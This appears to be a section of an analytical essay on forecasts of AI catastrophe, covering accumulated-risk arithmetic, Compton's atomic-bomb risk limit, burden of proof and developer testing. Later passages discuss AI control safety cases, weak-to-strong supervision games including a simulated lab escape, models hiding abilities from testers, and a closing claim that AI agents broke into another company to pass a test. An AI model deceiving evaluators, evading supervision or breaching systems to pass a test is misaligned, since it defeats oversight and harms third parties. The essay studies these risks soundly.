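People made this argument about nuclear war long before they applied it to AI. It is a more careful version of Snow's reasoning because it doesn't need his ten-year deadline. In *Rethinking National Security*, Martin Hellman calculates that a risk of 1 in 500 each year, over the 80-year life of a child born today, comes close to the 1 in 6 risk of one round of Russian roulette. The cumulative risk is about 15%.

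Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, defends the strong version of the argument. He thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and that war is all but inevitable if we wait long enough. He considers the objection that people can influence the risk, and replies that they can influence murder too. If a city has ten murders a year, we can still be confident that somebody will be murdered there in the next decade unless something changes drastically. Likewise, airlines are good at avoiding crashes, but planes still crash occasionally.

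The weak point, as in Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight, is the assumption that the yearly risk never falls. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total risk over all time is about 18%. It can't be more than 20%, because the yearly risks add up to 20% (10% for the first decade, 5% for the second, 2.5% for the third and so on). The table compares several ways a risk that starts at 1% might change.

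| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 99.996% | certain |
| Halves every decade | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on | 5% | 7% | certain |

If the yearly risk has a floor, a level above zero that it never goes below, disaster is certain eventually. The last row shows that disaster can also be certain when the risk falls towards zero, if it falls slowly enough. In that case the certainty has little practical meaning, because the chance of disaster would take about 10⁴³ years to reach 63%.

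Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues proved in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that the total risk over all time stays below 100% if people cut the yearly risk by the same proportion every year. It rises to 100% if they make no cuts, or if the cuts shrink at a constant rate. The third row of the table is a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, quoted by the political scientist Joseph Nye in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Nye also mentions the warning that the risk would never reach zero even if people halved it every year. That is true of the yearly risk, but if it started at 1%, the total over all time would be only about 2%.

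Nye thinks comparing nuclear peace to a series of coin tosses is misleading, because what happens in one year changes the risk in the next. The risk of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so high in 1962. James Scouras, in a chapter for Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, adds that the world changes too quickly for anyone to trust projections of nuclear risk over a decade or more.

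Rendall's reply about murder is partly persuasive, since a risk doesn't disappear just because people can influence it. But a city's murder rate is calculated from a record of many murders, which also shows how much the rate changes from year to year. No such record exists for nuclear war between great powers, let alone for superintelligence. Rendall also limits his prediction to a world without major change, and he wants governments to bring about such a change.

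### What would keep the risk from AI high?

Yampolskiy's best reason for expecting a floor is that AI keeps changing. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes him saying in 2024 that developers want a device that guarantees every new version of an AI will be as safe as the last, while the AI keeps rewriting its own code. Each version could bring a new fault, so experience with the old one might not make the new one much safer. The danger from a fault also grows with the AI's abilities. On the podcast, Yampolskiy said that today's systems do limited damage when they fail only because they can't do more.

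This is a plausible reason for the risk to stay high while AI is improving quickly. But disaster is certain only if the risk stays high, or falls extremely slowly, for as long as AI exists. Yampolskiy's paper repeats a thesis from his earlier work that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours hasn't failed, you should "just wait longer". No evidence could refute this, because any system that still works might fail later. The thesis also leaves out how long a system will last, which matters a great deal to the people it protects.

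A commenter replying to *Designing for perpetual control* argues that the same reasoning should apply to humanity, which also keeps learning and changing. If every such system is certain to destroy itself eventually, humanity is doomed with or without superintelligence. Rendall's paper quotes a claim that an asteroid will one day destroy most life on Earth unless people act. Accumulated risk therefore supports the doom claim only if superintelligence makes disaster come much sooner.

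If the forecast has a deadline, the argument needs a high yearly risk. For doom to be 99% likely within a century, the risk would have to be about 4.5% every year. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would require about 8.8%. He may well believe that the risk is that high, but his 99.99% forecast can't follow from small risks adding up, because 8.8% a year is already a large risk.

Dropping the deadline doesn't remove the uncertainty about the floor. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the yearly risk has a floor, and expects that without one, the risk would start at 1% and halve every decade. The chance of eventual disaster is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 84%. To reach 99%, they would have to be almost 99% sure of the floor.

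The same arithmetic applies to optimists. Unless they think the yearly risk is tiny from the start, they need to explain what would lower it and how quickly.

### Is there a law waiting to be found?

Rice's theorem and accumulated risk don't work like conservation of energy, but somebody might still discover a law that does. One reason to doubt it is that neural networks are so flexible. A large network can behave in many different ways depending on how its numbers are set, which makes it very hard to prove that it will always behave safely. The same flexibility makes it hard to prove that no setting of the numbers would produce a safe superintelligence. If networks are too flexible for anyone to put limits on their behaviour, neither can be proved.

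This argument isn't conclusive. Steam is also messy, and nobody can follow its molecules one by one, yet physicists can put a firm limit on how much work a steam engine will do. They can because energy is conserved in every collision, however complicated the engine, and because people have been testing that law for more than 150 years. A similar law for AI would have to be based on a property that every possible superintelligence has and that leads to disaster. Nobody has found such a property, let alone tested it.

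One candidate for an impossibility law is that a less intelligent being can't control a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy discusses the apparent exception of babies, who get their much more intelligent parents to look after them. He replies that babies are well cared for but aren't in control, and thinks humanity may have to choose between having a helpful guardian and staying in charge. If so, a law about control would not show that everyone will die. It might establish the broader doom claim, which includes permanent loss of power, but that claim would also cover a future in which people live long and happy lives under an AI's protection.

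AI safety also differs from perpetual motion in what effort can achieve. Better bearings will never make a wheel produce more energy than it takes in. Yet Berlinski (2023), in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, quotes Yampolskiy as writing that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", even if they never make it 100% safe. If he is right, AI safety is more like building a flywheel that has to keep spinning for a very long time. Friction will eventually stop any real flywheel, but better bearings make it spin for longer, and no law of physics requires it to stop within a century.

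## Must the builders prove safety, or the pessimists prove danger?

Nobody has found a law that makes superintelligence unsafe, but it hasn't been shown to be safe either, so pessimists can use the historical cases against AI developers. When Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the air, the people building it looked for a reason why it couldn't and found one by calculation. No AI company has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

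Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws the opposite lesson from the same story. It argues that people who warn of an AI catastrophe owe the public extraordinary evidence, and that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. It is right about probability, since a school on a volcano's slopes doesn't make an eruption more likely. But a council deciding whether to build the school should want much better evidence of safety than a farmer deciding whether to graze sheep there. In 1942 the bomb's designers checked for themselves whether the air would burn, without waiting for Teller to prove that it would.

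### Compton's three in a million

After Teller raised the problem, J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), she reported that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million.

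Later writers disagree about the number. Horgan gives it as slightly less than one in three million, while a 2025 paper on supervising AI gives three in 100,000, about 90 times as high. They also disagree about whether it was a limit Compton set in advance or the odds he calculated.

Some evidence supports the story. Compton had described his meeting with Oppenheimer in a book three years before the interview. In *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later played down how much concern remained in 1945. Time quotes Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but decades later he called it impossible and said that it had never been a matter of probabilities. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from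 first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion.

The evidence against a real calculation is stronger. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and he wrote elsewhere that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no odds. Many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat Compton's book almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

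The figure therefore probably didn't come from a calculation. Compton may still have set a limit, because choosing how much risk to accept doesn't require nuclear physics. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI companies compute an equivalent figure, the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author of the paper, has put that chance at about 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. But any such estimate depends on how often weaker AI systems are assumed to succeed at supervising stronger ones.

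The bomb's designers are an imperfect model for AI developers. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that LA-602 ends by calling for more work, and that OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model called for further research in similar words. The physicists wrote LA-602 a year after they tested the bomb, though Häggström writes as though they had gone ahead in spite of its caveat. They ran the test before anyone had set out the full argument, so pessimists who want developers to publish a proof of safety first are asking them to do more than the Manhattan Project did.

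### What to believe and what to permit

Compton's odds would be an estimate of how likely a disaster is, while his limit would be the highest probability at which the work may continue. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A passenger can be 99% sure that they would get across and still refuse. In the same way, the historical cases can give a good reason to stop a company that can't show its next system is safe, without making doom any more likely.

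Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, calls the principle behind this "big bang, low bar". The larger the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before we should take it seriously. Doctors in an emergency room treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet the higher standard of proof. Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger from AI need a far stronger case than people who raise it.

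The usual objection is known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says he will cause some enormous harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a harm large enough to outweigh your doubts. If tiny probabilities of huge disasters must always count, the principle seems to forbid almost everything. An American court came close to this position in 1946, when it overturned a decision allowing coal mining that might have undermined a railway. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Eric Johnson, quotes the court as saying that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also have closed the railway, because running trains puts lives at risk.

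Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI catastrophe are very far from tiny. His second point is better, though it depends on figures that many people regard as guesses. Even if 10% is a guess, a sceptic who wants to treat AI as a case of Pascal's mugging has to argue that the true figure is something like one in a billion, which is itself a confident claim.

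Price's principle also covers only when to take a warning seriously, which may mean no more than investigating it. Halting AI everywhere would be a far greater sacrifice than delaying Challenger's launch until a warmer day, so it needs more support.

Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough guide to how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because AI might save us from other dangers that threaten humanity. The last column of the table multiplies each limit by the world's eight billion people.

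| Suggested limit | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | 160 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

Aaronson's limit is 200,000 times Price's, so two people who agree exactly on the danger could still disagree about whether to accept it. Häggström also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

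It is also unclear who should choose the limit. The taxi driver at least asked his passengers. Medical ethics would give everyone affected the right to refuse, but no large project could go ahead if eight billion people each had a veto. Häggström thinks AI companies instead need democratic approval from voters who understand the risks.

### When do 10% and 99% lead to the same decision?

Suppose two officials both accept Aaronson's limit of 2%. One thinks that superintelligence built now would have a 10% chance of causing doom, and the other thinks 99%. Both estimates exceed the limit, so both officials have to vote for a halt. If a sceptic persuaded the second official to lower the estimate from 99% to 10%, that official would still have to vote for a halt.

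Their limit reflects how they weigh the stakes. Let b be the benefit of a superintelligence that turns out well, and l the loss if it causes doom, both compared with not building it. If p is the chance of doom, building is worthwhile on average only if:

(1 − p) × b > p × l, or p < b/(b + l)

Setting the limit at 2% means treating doom as 49 times as bad as success would be good. The first official would vote to go ahead only if she thought doom was less than nine times as bad.

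This is why campaigners can argue for drastic action from modest estimates of the risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", though MIRI's founder is far more pessimistic. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of 10–20% when he calls for action. In Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, and doesn't expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before the outcome is known. If he is right, governments will have to decide without being certain of either safety or catastrophe.

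The two officials disagree about what should follow the halt. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk tenfold. The first official's estimate would fall from 10% to 1%, which is under her limit, so she should fund the research and then allow superintelligence. The second official's estimate would fall from 99% to 9.9%, which is still far too high. He would need a fiftyfold reduction, and if he doesn't expect one, he should seek a permanent ban.

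They would also accept different levels of risk from a ban. If enforcing it carried a 20% risk of a war as bad as extinction, the first official should think the ban more dangerous than the AI, while the second should still support it. Homeland Security Newswire complains that almost any sacrifice becomes tolerable when weighed against extinction. That is a fair warning about what a 99% forecast could justify, so the forecast's soundness matters even if a 10% credence is enough for a halt.

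All of this assumes that a halt removes the danger. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, the risk may hardly change. Compton and Oppenheimer faced a similar problem. They pressed ahead partly because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and stopping the American project would not have protected the atmosphere from a German bomb. A demand for proof of safety therefore works much better if every builder has to meet it.

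### What do developers offer instead of a bound?

In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. Such a rating depends on how existing models behave in tests and on the company's own judgement of the results, so it doesn't establish a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

Häggström explains this kind of testing using the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from 2023. OpenAI tested each model's abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own. It rated each ability from low to critical and used the highest rating as the model's overall rating. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that users kept finding new abilities in models for months after their release. A capable model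 might also hide what it can do, so the tests can be trusted only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive its testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to find out.

He goes too far when he calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless". A test that uncovers a dangerous ability shows that the danger is real, and developers can act on it. Passing every test is much weaker evidence, because there may still be a dangerous ability that the tests failed to bring out. Tests are therefore better at showing that a danger is possible than at ruling it out, which is what a developer who has to prove safety must do.

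In its proposal of September 2026, OpenAI comes closer to accepting that burden. The proposal would require a safety case before training of the most advanced models could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, but requiring one doesn't provide that evidence.

One kind of safety case would rely on AI control, meaning precautions designed to work even if the AI is trying to get around them. This resembles a worst-case bound because it assumes that the AI's aims are bad. Developers would then need to establish an upper limit on what the AI can do, which is much harder for a system cleverer than they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) says that researchers have described a possible structure for such a safety case, but that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

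Another approach is to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues tested this in four games, including one where an AI hides a flaw in a computer program and another tries to find it. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system were 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about 9%. The estimates were 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% for the hidden flaws, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for judging a debate, where guessing would give 50%.

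Those numbers would be alarming in a safety case, but they are weak evidence about real systems. Engels and colleagues told the AI systems to deceive, rather than finding ones that did so unprompted, and assumed that abilities would keep improving linearly. And *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading company using this kind of supervision in production.

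Another problem with asking builders to prove safety is that they end up judging their own work. Johnson describes how this went at CERN. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but two years later other theorists showed that the LHC might. A CERN group then based its safety case on the theory that such holes would evaporate, which a leading physicist questioned in 2004. CERN commissioned the work that led to Giddings and Mangano's paper only after that. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC's safety came from CERN's theory division. One CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

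None of this shows that the LHC was dangerous, and outside criticism led to a much better safety argument, which outsiders could check against observations of old stars. But nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so an independent reviewer would have much less evidence to use.

### Can evidence and ignorance be kept apart?

A single probability doesn't show how much a person knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the evidence that it won't.

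He gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides might all have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance, which add up to 100%. Belief is C, Plausibility is 100% − N, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). The first two rows of the table are his examples, and the last two apply his method to a 99% forecast of doom.

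| Belief (C) | Certainty of no catastrophe (N) | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.99% | 0.01% | 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

The person in the last row can honestly say "99%" with almost no evidence that doom will happen, because they have even less evidence that it won't. Ruling out a catastrophe requires showing that its Plausibility is low, while predicting doom requires showing that its Belief is high. Arguing that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe keeps the Plausibility of doom high but adds nothing to its Belief.

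Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one. For example, suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine their views.

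Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be guessing at the numbers. They may even guess these numbers less accurately than probabilities, which they have had more practice with. He wants to make people say what they don't know, which is useful even if the exact figures are not.

But high Plausibility isn't enough to decide what to permit. Disaster from a new technology has a Plausibility of 100% for someone who knows nothing about the technology, and so does the stranger's threat in Pascal's mugging if nobody has any evidence about it. To justify a halt, a warning also needs some Belief. The warning about AI has some, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company to pass a test.
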